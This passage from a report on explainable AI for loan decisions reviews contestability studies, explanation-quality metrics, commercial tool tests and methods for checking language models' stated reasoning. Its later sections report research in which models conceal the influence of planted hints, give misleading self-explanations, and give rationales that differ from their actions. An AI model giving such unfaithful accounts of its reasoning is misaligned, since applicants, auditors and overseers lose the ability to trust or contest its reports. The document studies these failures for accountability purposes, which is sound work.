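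The two papers recommend similar remedies. Huang and Grote also want people to put their own what-if questions to the model, so that the bank can't choose only convenient counterfactuals. The number of questions would have to be limited, because with enough answers someone could reconstruct the model or infer other people's private data. Following Vredenburgh, they suggest case workers who would help people decide what to ask, as a doctor asks about habits a patient had not connected with a headache. Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, found that affected people also wanted help making sense of decisions, support in contesting them and clarity about who was responsible.

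A legally inadequate explanation can also give grounds for appeal. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla, 2026) presents a system that checks whether the reasons given for decisions about CalFresh, California's food assistance programme, follow the programme's rules. It judged about 98% correctly in a test of 50 real cases and 50 altered versions. But the altered versions only reversed the outcome, so that "income too high" became a reason for granting benefits. Real notices are likely to contain subtler faults, and the study doesn't measure how many do.

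### What people do with explanations

The largest recent test of whether explanations help people spot mistakes in credit decisions comes from Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). In *Credit where credit is due*, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) asked 8,860 British adults to imagine themselves as five credit applicants and to accept or challenge each decision. Two decisions were correct, and three were wrongful refusals caused by an incorrect record, relying too heavily on one fact, or ignoring relevant facts such as an income of £280,000. Participants earned money for correct answers.

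The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four kinds of explanation. The first listed all the data available to the algorithm, but not how it used them. The second listed only the factors that affected the decision, with the importance and direction of each. The third added averages and data sources, and the fourth also included the exact decision rule. The last three columns show differences from the first group in percentage points.

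| | All available data | Factors that counted | Factors with averages and sources | The same plus the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements overall | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |
| Spotted the incorrect record | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Spotted reliance on one fact | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Spotted ignored facts | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
| Felt confident about challenging decisions | 72% | +6 | +4 | +4 |

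People who learned more about how the algorithm worked became more confident and judged its decisions less accurately. Belton and colleagues suggest that the extra detail may have hidden the errors, or that people who saw the rule checked whether the algorithm had followed it instead of whether it made sense. Seeing a list of all the data may also have kept people aware of the ignored income.

Every group in the study received an explanation, so the study can't show whether any of the four explanations was better than none. Two of the three errors count as errors only because the decisions differed from the researchers' own predictions of who would miss payments. Still, the result is evidence against the assumption that a fuller account of the model makes people better at contesting its decisions. More of the people who saw the rule said they had enough information, so a lender that surveyed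 its customers would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

To challenge a decision, applicants have to do more than spot an error. According to the letters in the experiment, reproduced in the FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025), the lender could reconsider only if applicants gave "a valid, appropriate reason". The study didn't test whether participants could write a reason that would persuade a lender.

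Professionals who use AI systems also need explanations they can act on. For *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026) interviewed nine doctors and five teachers and linked 12 kinds of information to 60 actions, such as calling a pharmacist or asking for more details about the system. Some of these actions were only changes in attitude. One doctor, asked what they would do after learning which variables a model used, said, "I think I would trust the application more."

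Greater trust in an AI helps only if people place it in the AI's correct outputs. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) measured how often people switched from their own answer to the AI's. When given text explanations, people with no experience of AI switched in 76.7% of cases when the AI was right and 73.3% when it was wrong. People with experience were more discerning, at 51.1% and 36.9%. This analysis was exploratory, but an inexperienced reviewer who is persuaded almost as often by bad advice as by good would be little help to an applicant with a valid complaint.

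Reviewers may do better with evidence than with the AI's verdict. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people checked factual claims with different kinds of AI assistance, on cases where the AI was relatively unsure. When the AI's verdict was correct, showing people only the evidence it had found raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When the verdict was wrong, their accuracy was 64.0% with the evidence and 61.5% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Some other forms of assistance raised accuracy when the AI was right but lowered it when the AI was wrong. Checking a claim is easier than predicting whether someone will repay a loan, so the result may not apply to credit appeals. A bank could test this by giving some reviewers the applicant's documents without the model's score and others the documents with it, then comparing how many wrong refusals each group catches.

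## Comparing explanation quality across prediction systems

Suppose the bank decides to replace its loan model, and two providers each offer a model with explanations they call faithful. The bank wants to know whose explanations are better. Researchers have published many scores for explanations, but most come from comparisons that don't answer this question.

Some researchers compare two methods on one model, such as SHAP and LIME on the same neural network. The model stays the same, so any difference comes from the methods. Others run one method on two models. If SHAP gets a higher quality score on a scorecard than on a neural network, it may have explained the scorecard better, or the formula used to measure quality may favour scorecards. A bank choosing a provider, or a regulator looking at two lenders, has to compare complete products, in which the model, the method, the baseline and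 the wording can all differ.

A good result in one comparison doesn't carry over to another. SHAP might outperform LIME on a complicated model, but a product that applies LIME to a simple model could still give applicants more accurate reasons than one that applies SHAP to a complicated model.

### Scores that depend on the model

Researchers often compare models by comprehensiveness, the drop in a model's output when a tester removes the inputs an explanation identifies. In *Normalized AOPC*, Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) found eleven studies from leading machine learning venues that compared models on comprehensiveness or related scores, and showed that such comparisons can go wrong even when every explanation is perfect.

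In their version, the tester removes the inputs one at a time, starting with the one the explanation ranks highest, and averages the drop over all the steps. Their example has two models with four inputs, each either 0 or 1:

$$f_1 = 0.2x_1 + 0.3x_2 + 0.1x_3 + 0.4x_4 \qquad\qquad f_2 = 0.1x_2 + 0.7x_3 + 0.2x_4$$

When every input is 1, both models output 1. Since both only add, their weights are a perfectly faithful explanation.

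| Inputs removed | Drop in *f*₁ | Drop in *f*₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-ranked input | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Top two | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Top three | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| All four | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.90 |

The second model gets the better score because it relies mostly on one input, so its output collapses almost at once. Even a wrong explanation of this model, one that ranked *x*₄ above *x*₃, would score 0.775, which is still better than the first model's perfect explanation.

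Edin and colleagues' remedy is to find the lowest and highest scores that any ordering of the inputs could get, and rescale between them:

$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{A - A_{\text{low}}}{A_{\text{high}} - A_{\text{low}}}$$

Here *A* is the explanation's own score. This formula comes from the paper's algorithm. The equation in the paper's text instead subtracts the upper limit in the numerator, which appears to be a mistake because it would make every score zero or negative. Removing the inputs in the worst order gives 0.5 for the first model and 0.35 for the second. The perfect explanations therefore get (0.75 − 0.5)/(0.75 − 0.5) = 1 and (0.90 − 0.35)/(0.90 − 0.35) = 1, while the wrong explanation of the second model falls to 0.77.

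Interactions between inputs can shift the whole range of possible explanation scores. Another of the paper's models adds 0.7 if either *x*₁ or *x*₂ is present and 0.3 if either *x*₃ or *x*₄ is. Explanations of this model can score from 0.325 to 0.6. If the model instead requires both inputs in each pair, the range becomes 0.65 to 0.925, so the worst possible explanation of the second model outscores the best possible explanation of the first.

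Edin and colleagues tested eight attribution methods on 12 language models and five collections of text. The models used designs such as BERT and GPT-2 and were small by current standards. On short Yelp reviews, the highest possible score was around 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 could be nearly perfect or poor, depending on the model.

Normalising the scores mostly preserved the order of the methods but changed the order of the models. For comprehensiveness, the rank correlation between the raw and normalised rankings of methods, which is 1 when the rankings are identical, was at least 0.81 on every dataset. For rankings of models it ranged from 0.93 down to 0.25, with the lowest value on news articles. Normalisation is therefore needed when comparing models, though it can usually be skipped when comparing two methods on one model.

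The exact calculation tries every possible order of the inputs, and with 20 inputs there are more than two quintillion. A faster search keeps only the most promising orders at each step. On a powerful graphics processor, it took about a minute for a text with 100 inputs and about ten minutes for one with 512. Keeping five orders was enough for most of the datasets, but news articles needed 1,000. Small credit models are much easier because the 3.6 million possible orders of ten inputs involve only 1,024 different altered files.

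Normalised scores can exaggerate small differences. For the refused applicant in the loan model, removing income first gives an average drop of 0.6 and removing debt first gives 0.55. These are the only two possible orders, so an explanation that ranks income first scores 1 and one that ranks debt first scores 0. A tester should publish the two limits next to the score so that readers can see when they are this close. The score also depends only on the order of the features, so an explanation that gave income −0.4 and debt −0.01 would score as well as the correct Shapley values.

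Normalisation also removes a difference that a buyer may care about. The model that relies mostly on one input is easier to explain in a short letter, because a single reason covers most of what it did. Edin and colleagues think testers should measure this separately instead of letting it affect a faithfulness score. That seems right, but the bank should then look at both figures.

### What the benchmarks found

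The bank would have many metrics to choose from. Dembinsky and colleagues searched the literature for automatic ways of evaluating explanations, found 362 relevant publications, and sorted their metrics into 41 groups. The groups cover seven qualities, including fidelity to the model, brevity and speed. Toolkits such as Quantus and OpenXAI let developers run many metrics on the same explanation. Dembinsky and colleagues count 27 metrics in Quantus and 20 in LATEC, a benchmark for image models. With so many available, a provider can probably find a metric on which its product does well.

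*Compare-xAI*, an early attempt by Belaid, Hüllermeier and colleagues to organize the field, ran more than 16 explanation methods through more than 22 small tests in 2022 and reduced the results to a single number. Each test checks for an expected pattern rather than an exact answer. For example, if a model treats cough and fever alike, the explanation should give them equal importance. In pictures of handwritten digits, the pixels at the edge are always black, so a network learns to ignore them and an explanation should too. Expected patterns suit comparisons between products because methods with different baselines can all pass.

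No method passed every test. The benchmark averages the results into five categories and then into one score for "comprehensibility". It runs each test once, with the method's default settings, because Belaid and colleagues wanted to imitate how data scientists use the tools. This is a reasonable way to find out what a careless user would get, but one run is not enough for a purchasing decision, because methods that rely on random sampling could do better or worse on the next run.

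A newer benchmark looked at whether rankings of methods hold up when the model changes. Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues, in *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, tested 11 attribution methods on three image models, using ordinary photographs and ten collections of medical images. Averaged over six metrics, a different method came first on each model:

- SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, won on ResNet-50, an older type of network, but came near the bottom on ViT-Base.
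- Grad-CAM, which highlights broad regions, won on ViT-Base.
- Occlusion, which covers up one patch of the image at a time, won on CLIP.

ViT-Base and CLIP share a basic network design, but their developers trained them differently. The best explanation method can therefore depend on training as well as design, and a provider can't justify its choice of method by citing a benchmark on a different model.

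The averages also hide differences between models. Occlusion's sensitivity to small changes was 0 on ResNet-50, meaning it was perfectly stable, but 0.467 on ViT-Base and 0.494 on CLIP. Three of the six metrics measure faithfulness, two measure whether the highlighting falls on the relevant part of the image, and one measures stability. Averaging the six ranks therefore gives stability a sixth of the weight, without anyone having to justify that choice. Kowsar and colleagues also scored only images that the models had classified correctly. This keeps the results cleaner, but it excludes the mistakes, which are what people who contest decisions mostly care about.

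### When the metrics disagree

If one metric favours the first provider and another favours the second, the bank could average them. Looking for a more accurate metric would rarely help, because the metrics mostly test different claims about the model, as Shanklin and colleagues concluded after rewriting eight metrics in a common mathematical form.

The bank should pick the metric that tests the claims made in its own explanations, because an average of metrics that measure different things doesn't measure any of them.

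The procedure for refusal notices that Shanklin and colleagues examined came from researchers at Wells Fargo. It compares the applicant with an approved reference profile, uses a Shapley calculation to divide the difference in scores among groups of related inputs, and names the groups with the largest shares. The official commentary on the rules says that reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". This supports testing the reasons against the model instead of asking whether they sound plausible. But the commentary doesn't settle whether dividing the difference this way is better than measuring the effect of each change alone.

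### Commercial tools on credit models

The American non-profit FinRegLab and researchers at Stanford tested commercial explanation tools. Blattner and Spiess, who modelled lending as a game between a lender and a regulator, also worked on the test. Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023) describe it in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* as the only public, independent evaluation of its kind they know of. Seven companies took part: Arthur, Fiddler, H2O.ai, RelationalAI, SolasAI, Stratyfy and Zest AI.

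Most of the study compares tools on the same models. The researchers trained two simple models and two complex ones on American credit bureau data from 2009 to 2017. The complex models used hundreds of inputs. Five of the companies then named the four inputs that had counted most against each of 3,000 refused applicants. The researchers added four open-source versions of SHAP and LIME to the comparison.

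Nobody knew the true reasons for the refusals, so the researchers devised two indirect tests. The lookalike test finds an applicant who closely matches the refused one on the four named inputs. If those inputs explain the refusal, the model should refuse the lookalike too. The improvement test changes the four inputs in the applicant's favour and checks whether the model would now approve the loan. Repeating both tests with four randomly chosen inputs provides a benchmark.

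| Source of the four inputs | Complex models: lookalikes approved | Complex models: approved after improvement | Logistic regression: lookalikes approved | Logistic regression: approved after improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, largest values against the applicant | 4% | 13% | 9% | 9% |
| LIME | 28% | 3% | 18% | 16% |
| Random choice | 33% | 2% | 27% | 2% |

Lower figures are better on the lookalike test, and higher figures are better on the improvement test. On the complex models, SHAP performed far better than LIME on both tests, and LIME was hardly better than chance. On the logistic regression, SHAP performed better on the lookalike test and LIME on the improvement test, so a lender with a simple model would choose a different tool depending on which test it trusted.

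How a company used its method also mattered. Some tools ranked inputs by the size of their SHAP values and ignored the direction, so their lists could include facts that had helped the applicant. These tools did worse on the complex models than tools that listed only facts counting against the applicant. A buyer therefore learns fairly little from a product description that mentions only that the tool uses SHAP.

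Even the better SHAP tools had, on average, only 1.8 of four inputs in common for a given applicant and complex model. This is partly because these models have many near-duplicate inputs, such as mortgage payments 30, 60 and 90 days late. When the researchers grouped inputs of the same type, the overlap rose to about 2.3 out of four.

The comparison closest to what a buyer needs comes from companies that also built their own models with the same data. The improvement test gave these results for the products, whose names the researchers replaced with Greek letters:

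| Product | Average fall in predicted risk of default | Refused applicants approved after improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 8 points | 20% |
| Beta | 10 points | 13% |
| Gamma | 6 points | 11% |
| Delta | 8 points | 16% |
| Epsilon | 10 points | 38% |

Epsilon appears to do best on the raw scores, although Beta equals it on the average fall in risk. A model with few inputs would score well more easily, as *f*₂ did, and Blattner and colleagues think that differences in complexity probably account for some of the variation. The report also gives each company model's accuracy, but it changes the Greek letters from section to section to protect the companies, so nobody outside the project can tell whether Epsilon's good explanations came from the least accurate model.

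The companies also tried to find each refused applicant a realistic path to approval within a year. Most of the approaches needed an average of seven or eight changes per person on the simple models, but the averages were 62 and 137 on the complex ones. A bank that wants to give applicants useful advice might gain more from a simpler model than from a better explanation tool.

The study has other limits. The credit bureau required the researchers to hide the names of some inputs, so they couldn't test how tools turn technical inputs into the reasons people read. The models had also been tested much less than a real lender's would be. JPMorgan Chase, a large lender, helped fund the study, and state and federal regulators observed the advisory board's meetings.

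### Scoring methods against the AI Act

A buyer in Europe might prefer a score tied directly to the law, which Sovrano and colleagues provide for ten explanation methods. They marked each method from 1 to 5 on seven properties, such as stability, brevity and leaving out irrelevant inputs. A legal expert among them determined which of these properties each part of the AI Act requires. Their formula takes a weighted average of the marks within each of three categories (faithfulness, robustness and complexity), then averages the categories. Mandatory properties have a weight of 1, preferable ones 0.75 and partially required ones 0.5.

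For Article 86, the right to an explanation of an individual decision, SHAP gets 5 out of 5 for faithfulness, 4 for both robustness properties and 3 for brevity. Its score is (1 + 0.8 + 0.6)/3 = 0.8, the highest of the ten methods. Anchors is second with 0.68. Because the formula divides each mark by 5, a method with the lowest mark, 1, on every property would still score 0.2.

ChatGPT drafted the marks, and the researchers then checked them against the literature and changed every one. The final marks are therefore the judgement of the researchers, who say that the scores are not proof of compliance. The changes also suggest that the draft was a poor starting point, and people who revise a draft may stay closer to it than if they had started from scratch. Independent marks from a second group of experts would show how much the draft influenced the final ones.

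Sovrano and colleagues found that shifting the legal weights by up to 0.2 did not change their rankings. They didn't vary the marks, which are less reliable than the weights. For the technical documentation that providers must prepare, SHAP scores highest at 0.76, followed by RuleSHAP, a method that produces rules, at 0.73. Lowering SHAP's mark for stability from 4 to 3 would reduce its score to 0.72 and put RuleSHAP first.

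The framework also overrates SHAP by giving it full marks for faithfulness, since SHAP can give a negative number to a debt that played no part in the decision. The framework scores methods in general, so two products that use SHAP get the same result, however differently they use it. It can help a developer draw up a shortlist, but the bank can't use it to choose a provider.

### Whether any standard sets a pass mark

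Standards bodies such as ISO/IEC and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) could settle some of these questions by agreeing on a metric and a minimum score. Dembinsky and colleagues note that NIST treats explainability as a crucial part of trustworthy AI, but they report that the field still has no standard way to evaluate explanations and no consensus on metrics.

The law doesn't set a numerical threshold for explanation quality. Article 86 of the EU AI Act requires "clear and meaningful" explanations, and Blattner and colleagues observed in 2023 that American law generally set no defined thresholds for transparency. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's 2022 circular did not specify how lenders should validate their post-hoc explanations, and the bureau withdrew it in 2025, as Shanklin and colleagues point out.

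A single pass mark for every model would be a mistake. If a regulator required a raw comprehensiveness of 0.62, the model that needs either input in each pair would always fail, since its highest possible score is 0.6, while the model that needs both would always pass, since its lowest is 0.65. It would be more sensible for a regulator to standardise the procedure and require providers to publish the results.

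### A protocol for comparing two products

The evidence so far suggests a procedure that the bank, or a regulator, could follow with the two providers:

1. Fix the question before seeing any results. For refusal letters it might be "Which four facts counted most against this applicant, compared with people who only just passed?" Both providers then have to use the same comparison group.
2. Give both products the same applicants. They will not refuse exactly the same people, so the tester should report separately on applicants whom both refuse and those whom only one does. The sample should include decisions that later turned out to be wrong.
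3. Declare who had access to what. A provider may use the inside of its model to produce explanations, but the tester should calculate the scores by querying the product directly.
4. Normalise the scores for each model and publish the raw scores, both limits and the result for randomly chosen inputs beside them. The accuracy of each model belongs in the same table.
5. Use several metrics that suit the question, and report them separately. If they favour different products, the bank should see that.
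6. Repeat every run that involves random sampling, and give error ranges. With 3,000 applicants, a result of 15% is uncertain by about 1.3 percentage points either way. With 200 it is uncertain by about 5, which could easily hide the difference between two products.
7. Keep the test cases secret and replace them after each round, so that providers can't tune their products to them. The files should look like ordinary applications, because a product could treat obviously artificial ones differently.

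The third and seventh steps require a tester whom both providers trust with their systems. A regulator could fill this role more easily than a bank and spread the cost over many lenders.

Some products would still be hard to compare. A list of four facts and a counterfactual are different kinds of claims, so a metric designed for lists can't score both. The tester could ask every provider for the same kind of explanation, but might then be testing explanations that customers never receive. The tester could instead show people each product's actual letters and measure how well those people predict its decisions on similar files. This would capture the effect of the wording, but it would require a new experiment for every comparison.

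The protocol tests only whether explanations match the model. A product that did well on every measure could still use a false debt record, predict the wrong outcome or apply a cut-off that nobody can justify. The protocol also would not show whether applicants can use the explanations to win an appeal. In the FCA's experiment, people who saw the exact decision rule got worse at spotting wrongful refusals, though that rule would have scored well on a faithfulness metric. The results apply only to the versions tested, so a provider that retrains its model would need to have it tested again.

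## Comparing what language models say about their own reasoning

A provider could also sell the bank a language model that reads the whole application, decides, and writes its own reasons for the applicant. The reasons will probably read well whatever drove the decision. To choose between two such products, the bank needs to know which model's stated reasons reveal more about how that model decides.

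### Text written before and after the answer

A language model can give its reasons before or after it answers. A chain of thought comes before the answer and can affect it, because the model produces each new word based on the words it has already written. An explanation requested afterwards can't affect the answer, and the model only has to produce text that fits what it already said.

Either kind of text can leave out what drove the answer. The model does a huge amount of calculation for every word, and none of it has to appear in the text. If an applicant's address made the model more likely to refuse the application, the model can still write a sensible explanation that mentions only debt.

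A model's written reasoning can leave out part of how it reached its answer even when nothing rewards concealment. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) examines school mathematics problems, where a program can check both the reasoning and the result. Correct answers often came with invalid reasoning, especially on harder problems, so the written steps can't fully explain how the models got those answers.

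How much the chain of thought affects a model's answer also depends on the task. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes experiments from 2023 in which Lanham and colleagues cut a model's reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it. This affected the answers much more on some tasks than on others. A current model could probably decide a loan from a one-page file without writing anything first, so its chain of thought may have no more influence on the decision than an explanation written afterwards.

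### The hint test

Nobody can look up the true reason for a model's answer, but a tester can plant one. Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023, and Chen, Benton and colleagues applied it to newer reasoning models in 2025. It works like this:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again, adding a hint that points to a particular wrong answer, such as a remark that a professor favours B.
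3. Keep only the cases where the answer changes to match the hint.
4. Check whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

In the remaining cases, the hint very probably changed the answer, so reasoning that doesn't mention it omits the cause, though a few answers may have changed by chance. Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

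Young ran the test on 12 models whose developers had published the weights, using 498 questions. Some hints appealed to a professor's opinion or to the model's own earlier answer. Others put the answer in the question's metadata or in grading code, or presented it as improperly obtained. Depending on the model, 39.7% to 89.9% of the chains of thought acknowledged the hint.

Young also searched the reasoning and the final answers for keywords, and found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only about 28.6% of the answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it in their answers. The difference may also arise because final answers are usually shorter and leave out most things. In either case, an applicant who receives only the final answer will usually not learn about the hint.

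Outside auditors may not see a model's original reasoning. *Beyond Training* (2026), which checked the companies' documentation in May, reports that OpenAI gave customers summaries of its models' reasoning instead of the original text, and that several Anthropic models omitted the reasoning by default. The result of a hint test run on summaries also depends on what the summariser left out.

### One set of cases, three results

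*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) compares three ways of deciding what counts as acknowledging a hint, using the 10,276 cases in which a hint had changed an answer. The first searches the text for 38 patterns, such as "the professor suggested". The second runs the same search, then has a panel of three language models vote on any text without a match. In the third, Claude Sonnet 4 judges whether the hint served as a reason for the answer.

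| Share of cases judged to acknowledge the hint | Text patterns | Patterns plus panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 models | 74.4% | 82.6% | 69.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 94.4% | 97.6% | 89.9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 97.5% | 98.9% | 68.3% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 66.5% | 71.9% | 81.0% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 26.5% | 37.1% | 39.7% |

Qwen3.5-27B came first of the 12 models with the panel but seventh with Claude, while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. Seed-1.6-Flash came last under every procedure.

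The procedures give different results mainly because the pattern search checks whether the text *mentions* the hint, while Claude's task was to judge whether the text presents the answer as *depending* on it. Suppose a model writes that a professor suggested B, analyses the chemistry, and reports that it also arrives at B. The pattern search counts this as an acknowledgement, but Claude doesn't, because the text gives the chemistry as the reason for the answer.

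This kind of case accounts for much of the gap. When the hint was somebody's opinion, the panel procedure found an acknowledgement in 97.3% of cases and Claude in 53.9%. There were 883 cases where only the panel procedure found an acknowledgement, and 2 where only Claude did.

Young considers both readings defensible. For accountability, acknowledging dependence on the hint seems the better standard. The answer changed to match the hint in all these cases, so a model's claim to have reached it independently is probably false. But merely mentioning the hint still has some value. If a refusal mentions that a branch employee had noted a concern, the applicant at least knows to ask about the note.

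Claude's judgements have problems too. It counted a vague reference to the "expected format" as acknowledging a hint in the metadata, though few readers would have understood the reference. Young had no human judgements to check any of the procedures against, and recommends reporting the range of results instead of a single figure. Running a second judge is cheap, since Claude's verdicts on all 10,276 cases cost $48.99.

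Even with a perfect judge, these percentages could mislead a buyer because they leave out how often the hints swayed each model. Each model received 2,490 hinted questions. Hints swayed Seed-1.6-Flash 612 times, and by Claude's count it didn't acknowledge about 370 of those influences. Qwen3.5-27B has a much better percentage, but hints swayed it 1,308 times, and it didn't acknowledge about 415 of them. A bank worried about hidden influences might reasonably prefer Seed-1.6-Flash, even though it ranked last.

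Hints also change fewer answers in newer models, so the test has less to measure. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) call this the vanishing signal problem in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They quote Anthropic's documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company conceded that it had no viable dedicated test of whether the model's reasoning was faithful.

### Predicting the model's next answer

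Mayne and colleagues propose testing what an explanation reveals instead of what it hides. Their test measures simulatability, or how far an explanation helps an observer predict the model's behaviour, in four steps:

1. The model answers a question about one case and explains its answer.
2. The tester picks a similar case.
3. Another language model, the predictor, guesses how the first model will answer the similar case. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it.
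4. The tester gets the first model's actual answer and checks both guesses.

The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers, which the paper calls the *normalised simulatability gain*:

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

Here Acc is the predictor's accuracy. Suppose one product's explanations raise accuracy from 0.70 to 0.79, which is 0.09 out of a possible 0.30, or 30%. Another product's explanations raise it from 0.90 to 0.93, which is 0.03 out of a possible 0.10, also 30%. Without this adjustment, the second product would look worse only because its decisions were easier to guess. Normalising attribution scores serves a similar purpose.

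The adjustment also magnifies errors when there is little room to improve. If both final accuracies were one point higher, the scores would be 33% and 40%, and the products would no longer look equal.

The loan model shows how the test scores a partial explanation. Suppose a language model makes the same decisions as the loan model, and a predictor knows only that it refused an applicant with a low income and high debt. The predictor guesses that the applicant would have to improve both to be approved. The bank approves all three other profiles, so this guess is right for only one of them. If the predictor is told that "income was too low", it gets two right, for a gain of 50%. If it is told that "low income and high debt were too risky together, but either alone would have passed", it gets all three right, for a gain of 100%.

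Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. Five language models made the predictions. Explanations improved predictions for every model tested, with average gains between 11% and 37%. For the best models, explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions.

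Some explanations did the opposite. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if it leads all five predictors to the wrong answer. This happened in roughly 5–15% of cases, depending on the model. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It stayed on course and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the tester swapped the sexes, it swerved, though nothing in its first explanation had suggested that sex mattered.

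That alarming example wasn't typical. When the models predicted people's incomes, changes in education or occupation made misleading explanations more likely, but changes in race, sex or age made almost no difference. Mayne and colleagues conclude that most failures happened because the models had difficulty describing how the relevant facts affected their predictions, not because they were hiding social bias.

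A plausible explanation might help a predictor even if it was unrelated to the model's reasoning. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer.

| Model family | Gain from its own explanations | Gain from outside explanations | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
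| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |

In every family, the models' own explanations helped predictors more than outside explanations did, even when the outside explainer was the stronger model. This suggests that models can express some information about themselves that an outsider can't get from their answers. But outside explanations provided about nine-tenths of the benefit, so most of the gain came from a sensible account of the case, which another model could supply just as well.

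### How the test set-up changes the score

The cases used to test an explanation must be close enough to the original for the explanation to apply. In an example from Mayne and colleagues, a model's explanation includes the fact that a hummingbird weighs more than a pea, and a tester then asks whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. A wrong prediction of the model's answer may only mean that the predictor had no information about the model's estimate of a dollar bill's weight. To avoid this problem, Mayne and colleagues used real cases that differed in at most two recorded facts. Using real cases also avoided the nonsensical patient records that automatic editing can produce.

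Scores varied by subject, from an average gain of 6.0% on moral dilemmas to 42.8% on diabetes. A provider's score on medical questions is therefore a poor predictor of how well its models explain loan refusals.

Models that answer inconsistently also can't reach a full score, however good their explanations. Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-27B had similar gains, 35.6% and 34.9%, but Mayne and colleagues estimate that even a predictor who knew each model's most likely answer to every question would have reached only 77.8% for Qwen and 91.0% for Gemma. Qwen's explanations therefore achieved 46% of the possible gain and Gemma's 38%. Even so, a bank should hesitate to buy a model that gives the same applicant different answers.

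How much an explanation helps also depends on the predictor. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) used a weaker and a stronger language model as predictors to test explanations of general-knowledge answers. Explanations raised the weaker model's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and the stronger model's by about 15, because the stronger model already guessed well without them. Chains of thought and explanations requested afterwards were about equally useful.

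People gained much less from the explanations. Hong and Roth asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions, first without its explanations and then with them. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, a normalised gain of about 5%. Such a small difference could be due to chance. Their confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

Accuracy again depended on the follow-up questions, rising by six points on those that added background facts but falling by two on those written by GPT-3.5. People did well when an explanation stated a criterion they could apply to the new question. Other explanations were persuasive but uninformative. One compared postal workers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant inferred from this that the model would judge police work dangerous.

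The study had too few volunteers to establish how much explanations help people in general, but it gives a reason not to assume that refused applicants would benefit as much as the language models that Mayne and colleagues used. As in the FCA's experiment, greater confidence did not indicate better judgement.

### Which test suits accountability

The hint test suits an allegation that a particular factor influences decisions. A regulator who suspects that nationality affects loan decisions could submit pairs of applications that differ only in nationality, keep the pairs where the decision changes, and check whether the stated reasons mention nationality. The changed decisions are evidence of discrimination whether or not the reasons mention nationality. Checking the reasons shows whether applicants could have learned of the discrimination from their letters.

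For a bank choosing between two products, the prediction test is more useful. The bank can run it on the letters customers receive, without access to the chain of thought and without deciding what counts as an acknowledgement. The test also checks whether the stated reasons would hold for a similar person, which applicants need to know. The bank should choose the cases and predictors itself, and include human readers among the predictors if the letters are for people.

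But an average gain guarantees little to any one applicant. Mayne and colleagues warn that their measure may not give enough assurance where safety requires ruling out the worst cases. A product could have a high average because it explains routine refusals well, while misleading the few people whose ethnicity or age affected the decision. A regulator should therefore ask for the rate of highly misleading explanations, with separate figures for cases that differ in a protected characteristic.

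### A stated reason as evidence

A forum may not need faithful reasons. *Follow the Norm* argues that accountability has always rested on the account an actor offers, because nobody can observe an official's thoughts. On this view, auditors can treat a model's rationale as evidence even if the model produced it after the fact. The paper calls a model treated this way a "proxy actor".

Its experiments give the idea some support. The researchers trained three fairly small models on social norms about fairness and cheating, or on reversed versions of those norms. They gave the models dilemmas, such as whether to reveal a secret to a user's partner. Training on the reversed norms shifted the models' rationales from safety towards self-interest. An auditor who noticed such a shift could trace it to the training data, and then to the people who chose the data.

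The main objection comes from the same experiments, in which system prompts, the standing instructions that a deployer gives a model, could suppress the self-interested rationales or bring them out. The paper also reports that the actions the models chose diverged systematically from the reasons they gave. A bank could therefore improve its model's rationales by rewording the instructions, without making the decisions any fairer.

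A forum can also compare an account with other evidence, as courts do with the testimony of officials whose thoughts they can't observe. An inaccurate account would not satisfy the CJEU or the American credit rules.

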